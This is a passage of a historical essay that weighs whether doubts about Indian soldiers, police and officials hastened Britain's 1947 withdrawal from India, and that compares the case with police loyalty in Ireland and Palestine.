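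Kirpal Singh's explanation is doubtful because the governor already thought the force too small, and it could have failed to stop the killing even if every man in it had been impartial. Bristow's remark is more troubling for Marston because Bristow was an officer on the spot with no obvious reason to run down his own men, but by "varied" he could mean one bad company or half the force. To tell which, a historian would need to know which men in each battalion were ordered to fire on their own community and what they did. The broader point seems safe, since the soldiers did not go over to the two sides as whole units and start a war with each other, as normally happens when an army collapses in a civil war. India and Pakistan disbanded the force after about a month and divided the army between them.

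### The police from 1942 to 1947

The police were more exposed to local politics than the army. Soldiers lived in barracks, often hundreds of miles from home, while constables usually served in their own province and had to go on living among the people they arrested.

Even so, most of the police obeyed orders during the Quit India rising of 1942. Crowds attacked police stations, railways and telegraph lines, especially in Bihar and the eastern United Provinces. The police lost or abandoned some isolated posts, and some constables in Bihar joined the rising. The government needed the army to regain control of these areas.

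In 1946 constables went on strike in several places, including Delhi and Bihar. The Bihar police rebelled again in March 1947, and the provincial ministry used troops against them. The police complained mainly about pay and conditions, as prices had risen steeply. Unlike the constables who joined the crowds in 1942, the strikers had not changed sides. But the police had mostly stood up to violent attack in 1942, and some were now refusing duty even when they were not under attack.

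The change in provincial government probably mattered as much as pay. Congress ministries had resigned in 1939, so in 1942 British governors ruled most of the provinces where the rising was serious. A policeman who broke up a Congress crowd there could expect his superiors to protect and promote him. Ministries returned after the elections of early 1946, and law and order was normally the job of an Indian minister, who in a Congress province might be a man the police had arrested in 1942.

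Some officials feared that the new ministers would take revenge on them. The worry reached Westminster, where an MP, Brigadier Low, asked how many Indian and how many British members of the senior services had been charged since 1 January 1946 over the events of 1942 (Hansard's *Secretary of State's Services*). The minister had to request the figures from India. Low's question is not evidence that many officials were prosecuted, and it covered only senior men, not constables.

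Even a policeman with no sympathy for Congress or the Muslim League was safer arriving late at a riot if the rioters supported a local politician who might soon control his pay. He might willingly obey an Indian minister but be much slower to carry out an unpopular order from a British governor. The Bihar police strike does not clearly show British weakness, because it was directed at a ministry of Indians.

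Police in the Punjab might soon have to work for a different country. Most of them were Muslim, and partition meant that many men on both sides of the new border would have to leave their posts, their homes or both. There were too few European officers to watch them closely. In March 1947 the Indian Police, the senior corps that commanded the provincial forces, had about 350 Europeans for the whole of British India (Hansard, 1947).

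### The Indian Civil Service runs short of men

In *Manpower Shortage and the End of Colonialism* (1973), David Potter argues that Britain ran out of people to govern India. He defines colonialism as one state's rule over another land through its own officials, physically present there. By this definition, a territory without such officials is no longer a colony, so he asks how Britain ran out of them.

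Britain was struggling to recruit Europeans to the Indian Civil Service well before the Second World War. In the early 1920s a government committee looked into why so few wanted to join. Applications recovered in the depression, when educated young men had fewer choices, but by 1936 officials were running what they called propaganda to attract Europeans and had begun to select some without an examination. In 1938 they planned to take 14 Europeans that way, in addition to the 18 they expected to recruit by examination.

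The war then drew candidates away. In 1941 the Secretary of State telegraphed that he had found only four recruits for the ICS that year, and that the supply of qualified Europeans was "practically exhausted". He expected to suspend recruitment for the rest of the war and suggested not announcing this. A rule of thumb from 1919 called for 7.7 new entrants a year for every 100 senior posts, so a four-year gap would leave a province about 31 men short for every 100 posts.

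The number of Europeans serving fell by about a sixth between 1939 and 1947, more slowly than the argument might suggest. Potter counts 599 in 1939 and 585 in 1941. A minister reported 560 in March 1946, alongside 629 Indians (Hansard, 1946), and a year later the government put the number of Europeans at about 500.

Other published figures for the number of Europeans in the service in 1947 range from 300 to 608. The higher figure is hard to believe, since it would exceed the number before the war, despite years of hardly any recruitment. The lower one comes from a popular history. It might be right for the last months if officers were leaving quickly, but it does not fit the official figure for March.

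The service was in worse condition than its numbers suggested. Sir Stafford Cripps, a member of the Cabinet, said in March 1947 that by the end of the war many officers had already served their time and were staying on only under emergency regulations (Hansard's *India Government Policy*). There were few younger men to replace them. Potter cites this speech in his footnotes, so it is not independent support for his argument.

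Cripps's account also shows that the shortage was partly a choice. The government started a scheme to recruit both Indians and Europeans in June 1945. The following March it was still advertising for British candidates, while warning them that their appointments could end at any time. It gave up in June 1946. Cripps said that Indians would never have believed the offer of self-government if Britain had been hiring Europeans to carry on the Raj. New men would also have arrived too late, because the critical period was just ahead. Potter's claim that the British were short of officials is well supported, but by 1946 the government was letting the service run down because it intended to leave.

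More than half of the Indian Civil Service was Indian by then, and nobody had accused its Indian officials of disloyalty as a group. Cripps called them "most loyal" but said they naturally looked more and more to the parties that would hold power after the British left. An official despatch read in the House of Lords in February 1947 contained a complaint that officials had to serve "under two masters", the Secretary of State in London and the Indian governments they worked for (Hansard).

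Cripps argued that to win back their undivided allegiance, Britain would have had to announce that it was staying for at least 15 to 20 years, because an Indian official would not risk his career on a government that might be gone in five. He gave no calculation for the figure. He was defending a decision to leave, and a long period made staying look hopeless. His reasoning is still plausible, and it applies to policemen and soldiers with families to support as much as to senior officials.

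### Wavell's Breakdown Plan

Lord Wavell, a field marshal and viceroy from 1943 to March 1947, came to see the problem as that of an army holding too long a front. He proposed giving up part of the country so that Britain would need fewer reliable men.

Wavell's staff began work on what he called the Breakdown Plan in late 1945. At first it was mainly a bargaining device. Jenkins, then one of Wavell's advisers, drafted a version that November under which Britain would divide the Punjab, Bengal and Assam if the Muslim-majority provinces insisted on a separate state. The prospect of a smaller and weaker Pakistan might then persuade Jinnah to stay in a united India.

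During 1946 the plan became a timetable for withdrawal. British officials, troops and civilians would leave the Hindu-majority provinces and gather in the north, and Congress would take over the provinces they left. At one stage the plan was to leave six provinces. Wavell later reduced these to Bombay, Madras, Orissa and the Central Provinces. The British would hold Bihar and the United Provinces for the time being so that they would not appear to be holding only Muslim areas.

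Wavell told London that Britain could keep control for a year and a half at most, until the spring of 1948. He wanted a phased withdrawal to start by 1 March 1947. In the version he put forward on 19 December 1946, governors, senior officials and British troops would leave the first four provinces within three or four months, but Indian Army units would stay to avoid splitting the country. Britain would leave all of India by 31 March 1948.

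Wavell's plan assumed that British authority was weakening everywhere but that a smaller area would still be manageable. He had some solid evidence that it was weakening. He could count his British officials, and he knew that Congress ministers could threaten to resign whenever they disagreed with him, when he had too few dependable staff to run their provinces without them. Withdrawing from those provinces would end the threat. The 18-month limit was his own estimate, and he was also guessing that Congress would cooperate to avoid disorder in places it was about to govern.

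Wavell also relied on political forecasts. In September 1946 he sent London an Intelligence Bureau assessment of what Jinnah might do next, including stepping back from "the precipice of civil war" or playing for time. The assessment explicitly assumed that the current talks with Jinnah would fail. It gave Wavell no measure of how Muslim soldiers or policemen would behave if the forecast came true.

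Wavell knew that the plan had faults. The League might refuse it, the army might have to be divided, and moving troops out of the south could be difficult or even dangerous. The plan also had no good solution for the Hindus and Sikhs of the Muslim provinces. Some writers, among them Wavell's biographer Victoria Schofield, have suggested that his longer timetable might have reduced the killing of 1947 by giving people time to calm down. This is possible, but it would also have given the private armies in the Punjab more time to collect weapons, which they were already doing in 1946.

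The Cabinet had turned down a fixed date in June 1946. Its India and Burma Committee discussed the plan repeatedly that December and rejected it on 3 January 1947. Ministers objected to comparing the withdrawal to a military retreat. They wanted "a voluntary transfer of power" in cooperation with Indian governments, and did not want their plans to assume that law and order would break down. They also thought that leaving by stages would encourage India to fragment, and that they would need an Act of Parliament, which might be hard to pass. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, called Wavell defeatist and worried about the effect on Britain's position in the Middle East.

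None of these objections showed that Wavell was wrong about how long the services would last. The committee kept his plan in reserve for an emergency and recommended moving some officials and troops north, provided the move did not look like a withdrawal. On 20 February Attlee announced that Britain would hand over power by June 1948 at the latest, no more than three months after Wavell's date, and that Mountbatten would replace Wavell.

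## Did doubt about Indian forces make Britain leave?

On 20 February 1947, Attlee announced that Britain would leave India by June 1948. This settled whether Britain would leave, when and, to some extent, on what terms. Doubt about the Indian forces could have influenced any one of these decisions without influencing the others. For example, a general's warning in 1946 that the army might not hold for two more years could have hastened the withdrawal, but it would not explain why Britain already intended to leave.

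### The warnings from Delhi

Sundaram's *Trial at the Red Fort, 1945–1946* (2022) says that many of the British saw the Indian Army as the last safeguard of their rule. Johnson's *Transitions* (2014) cites a secret plan for dealing with unrest that defence headquarters in India drew up in December 1945. The whole plan depended on the loyalty of Indian troops, which the planners could not take for granted. Two months later Auchinleck secretly warned that the INA sentences could have caused a mutiny. In September 1946 Wavell wrote that law and order depended "almost entirely on the reliability and cohesion of the Indian Army". He did not expect the army to stay united indefinitely while both main parties preached communal war.

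Ministers in London came to much the same view. On 10 December 1946 the Cabinet concluded that British forces in India were not strong and that nobody could fairly expect the Indian Army to keep order in something close to civil war. It also ruled out going back to strong British rule, because neither the army nor the civil administration was "any longer capable of this". This is probably the best evidence that doubt about the army influenced the government, because ministers were speaking privately, ten weeks before they announced a date for leaving. Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, wrote in February 1947 that the only thing to do was to leave a place where you were not wanted and had "not got the force, or perhaps the will" to crush your opponents.

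But while Auchinleck had feared in February that Indian soldiers would side with nationalists against the British, the Cabinet feared in December that Hindu, Muslim and Sikh soldiers would take sides against one another. The director of the Intelligence Bureau wrote in September that there was a "very great" risk of Muslim troops and police breaking in Muslim-majority areas, and even joining the League in disorder. He added that his opinion on troops carried less weight than that of the director of military intelligence. The INA, in which Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs had served together, had little to do with this danger.

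The army had not yet failed either. On 31 December, three weeks after the Cabinet's conclusion, Wavell wrote in his journal that the police were doubtful in some provinces but that "fortunately the Indian Army seems unaffected so far". He did not think this could last if communal tension continued. Ministers were therefore acting on a forecast about the army. By the formula for usable force, a sensible government might well do so.

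The forecast depended partly on the British departure. Wavell believed that only British officers held the army together, and everyone knew they would soon leave. To that extent, the army was becoming less reliable because Britain had already decided to go.

### Attlee's alleged remark in Calcutta

In a 1955 BBC interview, B. R. Ambedkar, who had led the drafting of India's constitution, said the British had ruled in the belief that politicians could never shake the loyalty of Indian soldiers, and that Bose's army had destroyed this belief. His opinion is worth considering because he had sat on the viceroy's council during the war. But he offered it as his own analysis and said he did not know why Attlee had agreed to independence.

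P. B. Chakraborty, chief justice of the Calcutta High Court, said he discussed Britain's departure with Attlee in October 1956, when Attlee visited Calcutta and Chakraborty was acting governor of West Bengal. Chakraborty recalled asking why Britain had left in such a hurry when Gandhi's Quit India movement had faded long before 1947. By his account, Attlee gave several reasons, mainly that Bose's military activities had eroded the loyalty of Indian soldiers and sailors to the Crown, and described Gandhi's influence on the decision as "minimal".

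An article reprinted in Counterview (2022) traces this story to a letter Chakraborty wrote on 30 March 1976 to the publisher of R. C. Majumdar's history of Bengal. Majumdar printed a facsimile of the letter in a Bengali-language memoir in 1978. Ranjan Bora included an English version in a 1982 article, and G. D. Bakshi, a retired Indian general, later repeated the story in a book about Bose.

Chakraborty wrote the letter nearly 20 years after the conversation and nine years after Attlee's death. No other witness has come forward, and according to Counterview, Attlee made no similar remark in his speeches or writings.

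The article argues against the story, but some of its objections are weak. One is that Chakraborty wrongly called Attlee "Lord", but this is the normal way to refer to an earl. Another is that it would be odd for a man who was acting governor for less than three months to have moved into the governor's residence. But the previous governor had died on 7 August and the next took office on 3 November, so somebody had to act in between. Attlee was certainly at the residence on 22 October, when he met Nehru there, so he and Chakraborty could easily have talked.

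What they said is harder to establish. DailyO's *How Gandhi, Patel and Nehru colluded with the British* quotes a version in which Attlee names the naval mutiny as a separate reason, and Sanskriti Magazine's *Who Do We Actually Owe Our Freedom To?* also credits both the INA and the mutiny. Chakraborty asks about Gandhi's influence in general in Bora's version, but only about his 1942 movement in DailyO's. This changes the meaning of "minimal", since Attlee could have thought that a campaign crushed in 1942 had little effect in 1947 without dismissing Gandhi's whole career. After Gandhi's murder in 1948, Attlee said that Gandhi had been "the major factor in every consideration of the Indian problem" for 25 years, although people are often less candid in a eulogy.

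Chakraborty was also writing to praise a book by Majumdar, who had said in its preface that he could not accept that Gandhi's non-violent movement had won independence alone, or even mainly. An earlier work by Majumdar, as Gopal summarises it in *Excerpts from History of the Freedom Movement in India*, had already listed Bose, the INA trials and the naval mutiny among several causes of independence. Chakraborty may have remembered the conversation accurately, but he had just read and admired an argument that it supported.

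The story is therefore weak evidence of how Attlee ranked his reasons. His remarks to Pethick-Lawrence and the Chiefs of Staff are much better evidence that he doubted the army, and they show him weighing that doubt while he was still making policy.

### What Britain had already promised

Britain had already promised to go, which is the main difficulty for the view that the forces decided the matter. In March 1942 the wartime coalition sent Cripps to India with an offer. An elected Indian assembly would write a constitution as soon as the war ended, and Britain would accept it. India would at first be a Dominion, self-governing under the Crown like Canada, but could leave the British Commonwealth. Provinces could stay out of the new union, and a treaty would protect minorities.

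The Indian parties rejected the 1942 offer, and Cripps said it should be considered withdrawn. But that September Churchill, then prime minister, told the Commons that the offer's broad principles were settled policy. His Secretary of State for India, Leo Amery, confirmed in June 1945 that it stood "in its entirety". Labour's election manifesto that year promised India responsible self-government. In March 1946 R. A. Butler, speaking for the Conservative Opposition, accepted the goal of self-government "to which we are all pledged" (Hansard). Even Churchill, who detested the way Labour was leaving, told the Commons on 6 March 1947 that both sides of the House were bound by the 1942 offer (Hansard).

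Fear of the INA cannot explain the offer, because Britain made it within weeks of the fall of Singapore, when Mohan Singh had barely begun recruiting. Churchill did admit that the war had prompted it. He said Japan's victories had left Britain without any sure means of defending India, and the question was how best to rally Indians to defend their own country. Britain was making promises because it needed Indian help, which gives some support to Robinson's theory that empires depended on local cooperation but is not evidence that ministers expected a mutiny.

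The promise had conditions, however. Amery had said that the main elements in Indian national life must consent to the new constitution, and Congress and the Muslim League could not agree on one. A British government that wanted to stay could have used this disagreement to delay leaving for years without formally breaking its word. The promise explains why Britain would leave once the Indian parties agreed, but not why Attlee set a date while they still disagreed.

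### When did the Cabinet decide to send its mission?

Popular accounts sometimes claim that the naval mutiny forced Britain to negotiate, and the timing makes it look that way. The sailors' strike began in Bombay on 18 February 1946. The next day Attlee told the Commons that three Cabinet ministers would go to India, on what became known as the Cabinet Mission, to seek agreement on how to frame a constitution.

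Attlee could hardly have arranged to send three ministers to India in response to a signals school's refusal to work only a day earlier. In his announcement, recorded in Hansard (1946), he said that the King had approved the plan and the viceroy fully agreed with it. He had already chosen the ministers and arranged for others to do their work while they were away. One was the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for Britain's own navy, and Attlee took over his duties himself.

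Counterview dates the Cabinet's decision to 22 January 1946, nearly four weeks before the strike, and says ministers had planned the announcement a week in advance. It cites no Cabinet minute for this, so the exact day is somewhat uncertain, but a decision before the strike fits everything Attlee said in February. British airmen near Karachi were just beginning their own strike on 22 January, so ministers were probably not reacting to that either.

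The usual reply, that the unrest began well before January, is correct. The first INA trial and the first Calcutta riots came in November, when Auchinleck was already unsure of his men, and Attlee raised the army's loyalty with Pethick-Lawrence in December. These events make it very likely that ministers had the army in mind when they decided on the mission.

But the mission's plan predated the trials. On 19 September 1945 Wavell had announced that after the elections he would discuss with elected Indians how to frame a constitution, then set up a body to write it, and form an executive council with the support of the main parties. Attlee presented the mission as a way to carry out this programme. The Communist writer R. Palme Dutt, a critic of Attlee, complained in *What Next* that the mission brought no new policy, and quoted Pethick-Lawrence telling the Lords that it did not alter the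 September statement in any way.

The winter's unrest may still have affected how the government carried out the plan. Wavell could have held the discussions himself, but London sent three senior ministers who could make decisions on the spot. Patrick, an India Office official, told an American diplomat that the government wanted to avoid the delays of Cripps's 1942 negotiations and to show clearly that it was serious (State Department 1946, telegram of 21 February). Patrick had misgivings about "throwing in all our reserves" at once, since it would be hard to know what to do next if the mission failed. He added that Pethick-Lawrence was elderly and might find the journey difficult in the weather later in the season.

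The American asked whether famine and riots had prompted the mission, and Patrick said no. His answer is limited evidence of Britain's motives, because the question was not about soldiers and a British official was unlikely to tell a foreign government that riots had forced the Cabinet to act. A government worried about its army would also have had good reason to prove it was serious. The INA trials could plausibly explain some of the urgency, though no document from January 1946 has been found that confirms this.

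The naval mutiny ended within a week, and the mission left for India the following month on the terms already announced. Ministers and officials mostly blamed others for the mutiny. Wavell told Attlee that the main cause was Congress leaders' speeches since September. Arthur Henderson, the junior minister for India, suspected the Communists but also blamed the example of unruly British and American troops, according to another State Department (1946) telegram. Nobody seems to have proposed changing the policy on India's future because of the mutiny. Attlee did not set a date for leaving until a year later.

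### What Attlee and Cripps told the Commons

Attlee came closest to discussing the army's loyalty in public on 15 March 1946, just before the Cabinet Mission left for India. *Address given by Clement Attlee to the House of Commons* (1946) contains one sentence on the subject. He said that nationalism had once belonged mainly to a few of the educated classes but had now spread right through the country, "not least, perhaps, among some of those soldiers" who had served so well in the war.

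Writers who think the forces decided the matter can reasonably read Attlee's remark as a hint that he doubted the army. He made it three weeks after the naval mutiny, and a prime minister could hardly have told Parliament that he distrusted his own army. But he qualified the remark with "perhaps" and "some", and he was making a different argument, that Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs shared a demand for self-government despite their differences. The army was a good example. He went on to say that a nation which had twice sent its sons to die for freedom should be free to decide its own future. Soldiers could want self-government and still obey orders, as most had done throughout the winter.

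Cripps defended the decision to fix a date a year later, on 5 March 1947. According to Hansard, he said the government had faced two alternatives. It could strengthen British control with more officials and "a considerable reinforcement of British troops", and stay for at least 15 to 20 years. Or it could make one more attempt to bring the Indian parties together and warn them that time was limited. He said it could not keep responsibility for India indefinitely "when we had not the power to carry it out".

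Cripps blamed this loss of power mainly on the shortage of officials and on the demobilisation of British forces, which MPs of all parties had been demanding. He said only that more and more of the Indian Army's officers were Indian, and that an Indian now held the defence portfolio in Delhi. He did not call the army unreliable. The Cabinet had been franker in December, but Cripps was speaking in public while Indian soldiers were trying to stop riots in the Punjab, and admitting doubt might have made things worse.

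Sir John Anderson, a former governor of Bengal, replied for the Opposition. He noticed that the government had two arguments for a fixed date, that it would jolt the Indian parties into agreeing and that Britain could not hope to carry on beyond 1948 in any case. He doubted the first, because a party that disliked the way things were going could wait for the British to leave. He called the second "a very terrifying one". Churchill suggested the name "Operation Scuttle" and thought the time limit would end any chance of Indian unity.

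Neither man's objection included a plan for staying. The Opposition's amendment reaffirmed that India should govern itself as soon as possible. It criticised the "arbitrary date" and the lack of protection for minorities and officials, but did not ask for more troops. Cripps could also cite two former viceroys in the House of Lords who disliked both alternatives but saw no third.

### What would it have taken to stay?

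Cripps gave the number of years but didn't say how many troops Britain might have needed. We can make a rough estimate from the limits that the Peel Commission set in 1859 on the ratio of Indian to European troops. Johnson reports that the Indian Army was due to shrink to 340,000 men by mid-1947. The table applies the commission's limits to an army of that size and, for comparison, a ratio close to the one in 1939.

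| British to Indian troops | British troops needed | Man-years over 15 years | Man-years over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (roughly as in 1939) | 68,000 | 1.0 million | 1.4 million |
| 1 to 3 (Peel limit for Madras and Bombay) | 113,000 | 1.7 million | 2.3 million |
| 1 to 2 (Peel limit for Bengal) | 170,000 | 2.6 million | 3.4 million |

The garrison in 1939 was about 40,000. If each man had served two years in India, the two Peel ratios would have meant sending roughly 850,000 to 1.7 million men over the whole period. The difference between the top and bottom rows, about 100,000 men at any time, is a crude measure of how many more British soldiers the government would have needed if it distrusted the Indian Army than if it trusted it as much as it had in 1939.

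These figures are only illustrative and could be too low. The commission applied its limits to cavalry and infantry, and it was planning for a country that the army had just reconquered. In 1947 Britain would have had to hold India against every major party. In 1942 it had faced only Congress, and most of the police still obeyed orders, yet the rising fully stretched the Indian Army and its British units. In 1946, when the Indian Army still had some 800,000 men, Auchinleck already thought it too small for its internal security work.

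Britain would have needed far fewer extra officials, but they would have taken longer to recruit. In its last peacetime plans, from 1938, the government intended to recruit about 32 Europeans a year to the ICS. At that rate, it would have needed nearly 16 years to replace the 500 or so Europeans still serving in March 1947. This falls within Cripps's range of 15 to 20 years, though he did not explain the figure that way. He may have taken it from Wavell, who wrote in September 1946 that he assumed London would not announce another 15 or 20 years of British rule.

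Wavell expected the announcement of a long stay to rally support, and Cripps thought nothing less would win back Indian officials. But the officials would have had to believe it. British ministers had been promising self-government for years, and a new government could reverse the decision after the next election, so an Indian police inspector would have taken a considerable risk by relying on it.

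Cripps said the government had no hesitation in rejecting a plan to stay for more than a decade against the wishes of Indians. He said it would break Britain's promises, turn every Indian party against Britain, and leave the viceroy and governors to rule without any representative Indian government. He also thought the plan politically impracticable at home and abroad. Britain was short of workers, and he was certain its people would not agree to keep large numbers of troops in India for this purpose. Dalton thought hardly anyone in Britain cared about India "as long as British people are not being mauled about out there".

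Many of the men would have objected too. British airmen had gone on strike over slow demobilisation months after the war ended, and conscripts sent to hold India into the 1960s might have been no more patient. Bevin told Attlee on New Year's Day 1947 that setting a date for withdrawal was defeatist, but his objection was of little use unless Britain could find the troops to stay.

Britain could probably have found the troops, since it had raised far larger forces during the war. It chose not to undertake a long occupation, which would have required men and money and meant breaking promises. Doubt about Indian soldiers and officials made such an occupation a much greater burden than before.

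### What difference did the doubts make?

The evidence that doubt about the Indian army caused Britain to leave at all is weak. If Auchinleck had been able to assure the Cabinet in 1946 that every Indian battalion would obey any order for the next ten years, the Labour government probably still would not have decided to stay. It was committed to self-government and short of officials, and the British public had little interest in India. A Conservative government might have used the quarrel between Congress and the League as a reason to wait, and then a reliable army would have mattered more.

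The evidence on timing is much stronger. Cripps asked what assurance there was that, if Britain had chosen a date later than June 1948, it could "discharge our responsibilities after that later date". Lord Ismay, who went to India in March 1947 as Mountbatten's chief of staff, had wondered before he left whether June 1948 was too early. After a week there he decided it was too late, because Britain would soon have enormous responsibilities and no power to carry them out. Like Wavell, he was thinking of the whole machinery of government, and he mentioned exhausted British officials and British forces that were little more than a token.

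The doubts that hastened the withdrawal were thus mostly about the police, the civil service and the number of British troops. The Indian Army mattered mainly because it seemed the most likely to fail next. Ministers also hoped that naming a date would jolt the Indian parties, and they might have wanted a date for that reason even if the army had been dependable. Nobody can say how much longer Britain would have stayed without these doubts, but a few years seems more likely than a few decades. Johnson likewise explains the withdrawal by a combination of unrest in India and new priorities at home.

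The effect on the terms of withdrawal is harder to judge. Churchill accused the government of abandoning three parts of the 1942 offer: the period as a Dominion, Britain's pledges to minorities and princes, and the requirement that the main communities agree. Attlee had moved away from all three in his speech of March 1946. He said that India had a right to choose independence outright, that a minority could not veto the advance of the majority, and that Britain could not hand over government and keep the power to intervene on behalf of minorities. The speech came nine months before the Cabinet's gloomy conclusion about the army, which therefore cannot have caused the change. The INA trials might have contributed, but Attlee's stated reasons were political.

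Doubt about the army probably limited Britain most in its dealings with the Muslim League. The Intelligence Bureau's director warned that using troops against the League "might involve the disintegration of the Indian Army". If he was right, Britain could not have forced the League to accept a united India. Cripps also objected on moral grounds, saying that Britain should not use force to impose the will of one community on another. He may well have meant it, but the risk to the army also made that principle easier to follow.

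Ministers still had some trust in Indian soldiers. In May 1947 Attlee told the Cabinet that Mountbatten wanted to suppress the first signs of communal war promptly and ruthlessly, with tanks and aircraft if necessary, and the Cabinet backed him. With so few British troops left, Mountbatten would have had to rely largely on the Indian Army.

The Indian parties, too, wanted to keep the army in working order. They all asked for British officers to stay for a time to help divide it between India and Pakistan and build up the two new forces. The government in London thought the officers could not stay if the new countries became republics at once, so it solved the problem by offering them Dominion status for the time being. This restored the interim stage that Churchill had accused the government of throwing away.

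## Where did local police and troops break before British rule ended?

In India the police faltered before the army did, but by then the British government already intended to leave. Ireland, Palestine, Cyprus and Aden are better tests of whether doubts about local forces drove Britain out. In each, local policemen or soldiers stopped doing what the British needed while Britain still ruled. If those doubts forced Britain out, the decision to leave should have come fairly soon after the men stopped cooperating.

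Loyalty broke down mostly in the police. Killingray and Anderson, in *Policing and decolonisation*, note that the police dealt more directly with nationalist protest than any other arm of government, yet historians took little interest in them. Their book covers eight British territories, including Ireland, Palestine and Cyprus.

### The Royal Irish Constabulary

The Royal Irish Constabulary (RIC) policed all of Ireland outside Dublin. Leeson (2003), in *The Black and Tans*, counts 9,276 constables and sergeants at the start of 1920. Nearly all were Irish and most were Catholic. They had carbines and lived in barracks, but after decades of quiet they spent much of their time taking the census and inspecting weights and measures. Each man fired 21 practice rounds a year. Outside Belfast and the training depot, fewer than 8,000 men in about 1,300 small stations covered the country.

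In January 1919 guerrillas of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) shot dead two constables of the Royal Irish Constabulary (RIC). That April Éamon de Valera, president of the rebel parliament, denounced the police as agents of a "foreign usurper", and the republican party Sinn Féin began a boycott of policemen and their families. Gannon's *The Black and Tans and Auxiliaries* puts the number of police killed by the end of 1919 at 13. The IRA also intimidated potential recruits. One night in July 1920, about 25 men broke into a house in County Cavan, took the family's shotgun and made the son swear not to join the RIC.

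By that summer, an average of 52 constables were applying to resign and 48 were retiring each week, while only seven Irishmen were enlisting. Some of those who resigned feared for their families. Others objected to carrying bombs, disliked how their comrades treated people, or supported the rebels.

Length of service also affected whether men left. In the East Riding of Galway, 36 per cent of the men who had enlisted between 1900 and 1909 left during 1920, compared with 18 per cent of those who had enlisted later. But none of the 19 constables with 20 to 24 years' service left, presumably because a man could retire on half pay after 25. The pension did little to make such men fight, and an inspector in another county complained that his older men were "playing for safety".

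The best-known refusal took place at Listowel, in County Kerry, on 19 June 1920, when Colonel Gerald Smyth, the police commissioner for Munster, addressed the constables there. According to Constable Jeremiah Mee, Smyth told them to shoot suspects on sight and promised that no policeman would get into trouble for it. Mee took off his cap and belt and laid down his arms, and his comrades would not let Smyth arrest him. Smyth denied giving such an order, and the IRA killed him in Cork a month later. Only a dozen or so men took part at Listowel, but republicans spread the story. The Military Archives' *RIC dismissals and resignations during the revolutionary period* records that Constable John Synnott and several others at nearby Newtownsandes resigned the same month because they would not work with newly arrived British recruits.

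Some accounts say that 1,100 men resigned within three months of Listowel. Leeson's weekly averages suggest fewer than 700 resignations over three months, and slightly fewer retirements. He also writes that the force shrank by almost 1,300 between July and September, but this looks like the number who left. By his own figures, nearly 1,000 recruits joined in the same weeks, so the net loss was probably closer to 300.

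Even so, the force had to give up much of the countryside. It closed small stations to strengthen the rest, and in the West Riding of Galway the number of stations fell from 56 before the First World War to 18 by March 1921. In one district of Donegal it closed every station, and the deputy head of the RIC wrote that the district seemed to have become "a miniature Republic".

The government filled the gaps with British ex-soldiers. The first joined in January 1920, and their mixed uniforms of dark police green and army khaki earned them the nickname "Black and Tans". They were ordinary constables who lived and worked alongside Irish ones. From July the government also recruited former officers into a separate Auxiliary Division, which operated in heavily armed companies. History Ireland's *Who were the Black-and-tans?* counts 13,732 new recruits of all kinds up to the truce of July 1921,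 when the force stood at about 14,500. It had begun with nearly 10,000, so roughly 9,000 men must have died or left in 18 months, including many of the newcomers.

In August 1920 the prime minister, David Lloyd George, told the Commons that Britain could never concede secession "except as a result of disaster and defeat". Sixteen months later he signed a treaty that made most of Ireland a self-governing Dominion. The police had broken down before the treaty, so the order of events fits the argument. But Parliament had passed a law for Irish Home Rule in 1914, so the dispute was largely over how much independence Ireland would get.

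The government also had about 50% more policemen when it agreed to the truce than at the start of 1920, so it was not short of them. Not all the Irish constables had given up. Guerrillas killed 141 Irish and 102 British constables in the year before the truce. If the RIC's troubles pushed Britain towards a settlement, it was probably mainly because of how the men it brought in behaved.

### Arab policemen in Palestine

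In 1922 about 640 former Black and Tans and Auxiliaries went to work in Palestine, which Britain ruled under a League of Nations mandate. Alon explains in *Bridging Imperial, National, and Local Historiographies* that the Palestine police were mostly Arabs at first, and that several had joined in the riots of 1920 and 1921. The British therefore created a separate British force, and enlarged the British part of the police again after the riots of 1929. The official inquiry into those riots, quoted in JTA's *Fundamental Cause of Riots Laid to Arab Hostility*, found that the police as a body "were not to be relied upon" once firing had started.

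At the end of 1935, the Palestine Police had 1,465 Arabs, 746 Britons and 365 Jews, according to Hansard (1936). In April 1936, Palestinian Arabs began a general strike against British rule and Jewish immigration, and the strike grew into an armed revolt.

The police in Palestine came close to mutiny in 1936, according to the British General Staff's history of that year, *Military Lessons of the Arab Rebellion in Palestine 1936* (1938, Qatar Digital Library). On 1 June the head of the police warned the British commander, Air Vice Marshal Peirse, of serious incidents in the barracks at Jerusalem and Nablus. He said he could no longer rely on his Arab policemen, who might go over to the rebels with their weapons. Peirse asked for another infantry brigade and for martial law. The High Commissioner agreed to the brigade but insisted on "reasonable moderation" otherwise.

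The expected mutiny by the Arab police never happened. Rebels had been threatening policemen's families, and the men found it hard even to buy food. Once the government dealt with these difficulties, there was no more open trouble in 1936. But the General Staff concluded that, with some exceptions, the Arab police were no longer useful against the revolt, though they still directed traffic and dealt with ordinary crime. In the formula for usable force, hardly any of them had defected, but the government could no longer rely on them for the work it most needed.

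The staff thought that nearly every Arab in Palestine sympathised with the rebels to some degree. In June 1936, 137 senior Arab officials and judges wrote to the High Commissioner to protest against the policy of repression. No Arab police officer signed, but the copy at the Qatar Digital Library also records leaks of information from the police. JTA's *Palestine Quiet Warship Anchors at Haifa* reported that the authorities had disarmed more than a dozen Arab policemen for disobeying orders.

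The revolt grew worse in 1937 and 1938, and Arab policemen were in greater danger. The UK government's *Report on the Administration of Palestine and Trans-Jordan for the year 1938* describes an armed band murdering six of them in their billet in April 1938. The next month gunmen shot two Arab sergeants dead in Haifa.

In July 1938 an MP asked about a report that rebels had surrounded the police station at Tulkarm and disarmed 22 policemen. The minister replied that several Arab supernumeraries, or extra policemen, had resigned and handed in their weapons, and that someone had stolen 22 rifles from the shed that night (Hansard, 1938). The government lost the men and the rifles in both accounts, but in the minister's the police had not surrendered to rebels.

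Most Arab policemen in Palestine stayed at their posts in 1936, so the common claim that the force "collapsed", which Chetrit re-examines in *A Truncheon and a Gun*, seems too strong for that year. But the government stopped depending on Arab policemen. It recruited more Britons and enlisted thousands of Jewish supernumeraries, many of them to guard Jewish settlements. By 1939 the regular force was 55 per cent British, 35 per cent Arab and 10 per cent Jewish.

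Britain put down the revolt by 1939 with large army reinforcements. The rebels still won concessions that May, when Britain restricted Jewish immigration and promised Palestine independence within ten years. But Britain did not decide to leave until 1947, when its main opponents were Jewish. By then the police had 9,000 men, 62 per cent of them British, so a shortage of British policemen is unlikely to explain the decision.

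### Greek Cypriots leave the police

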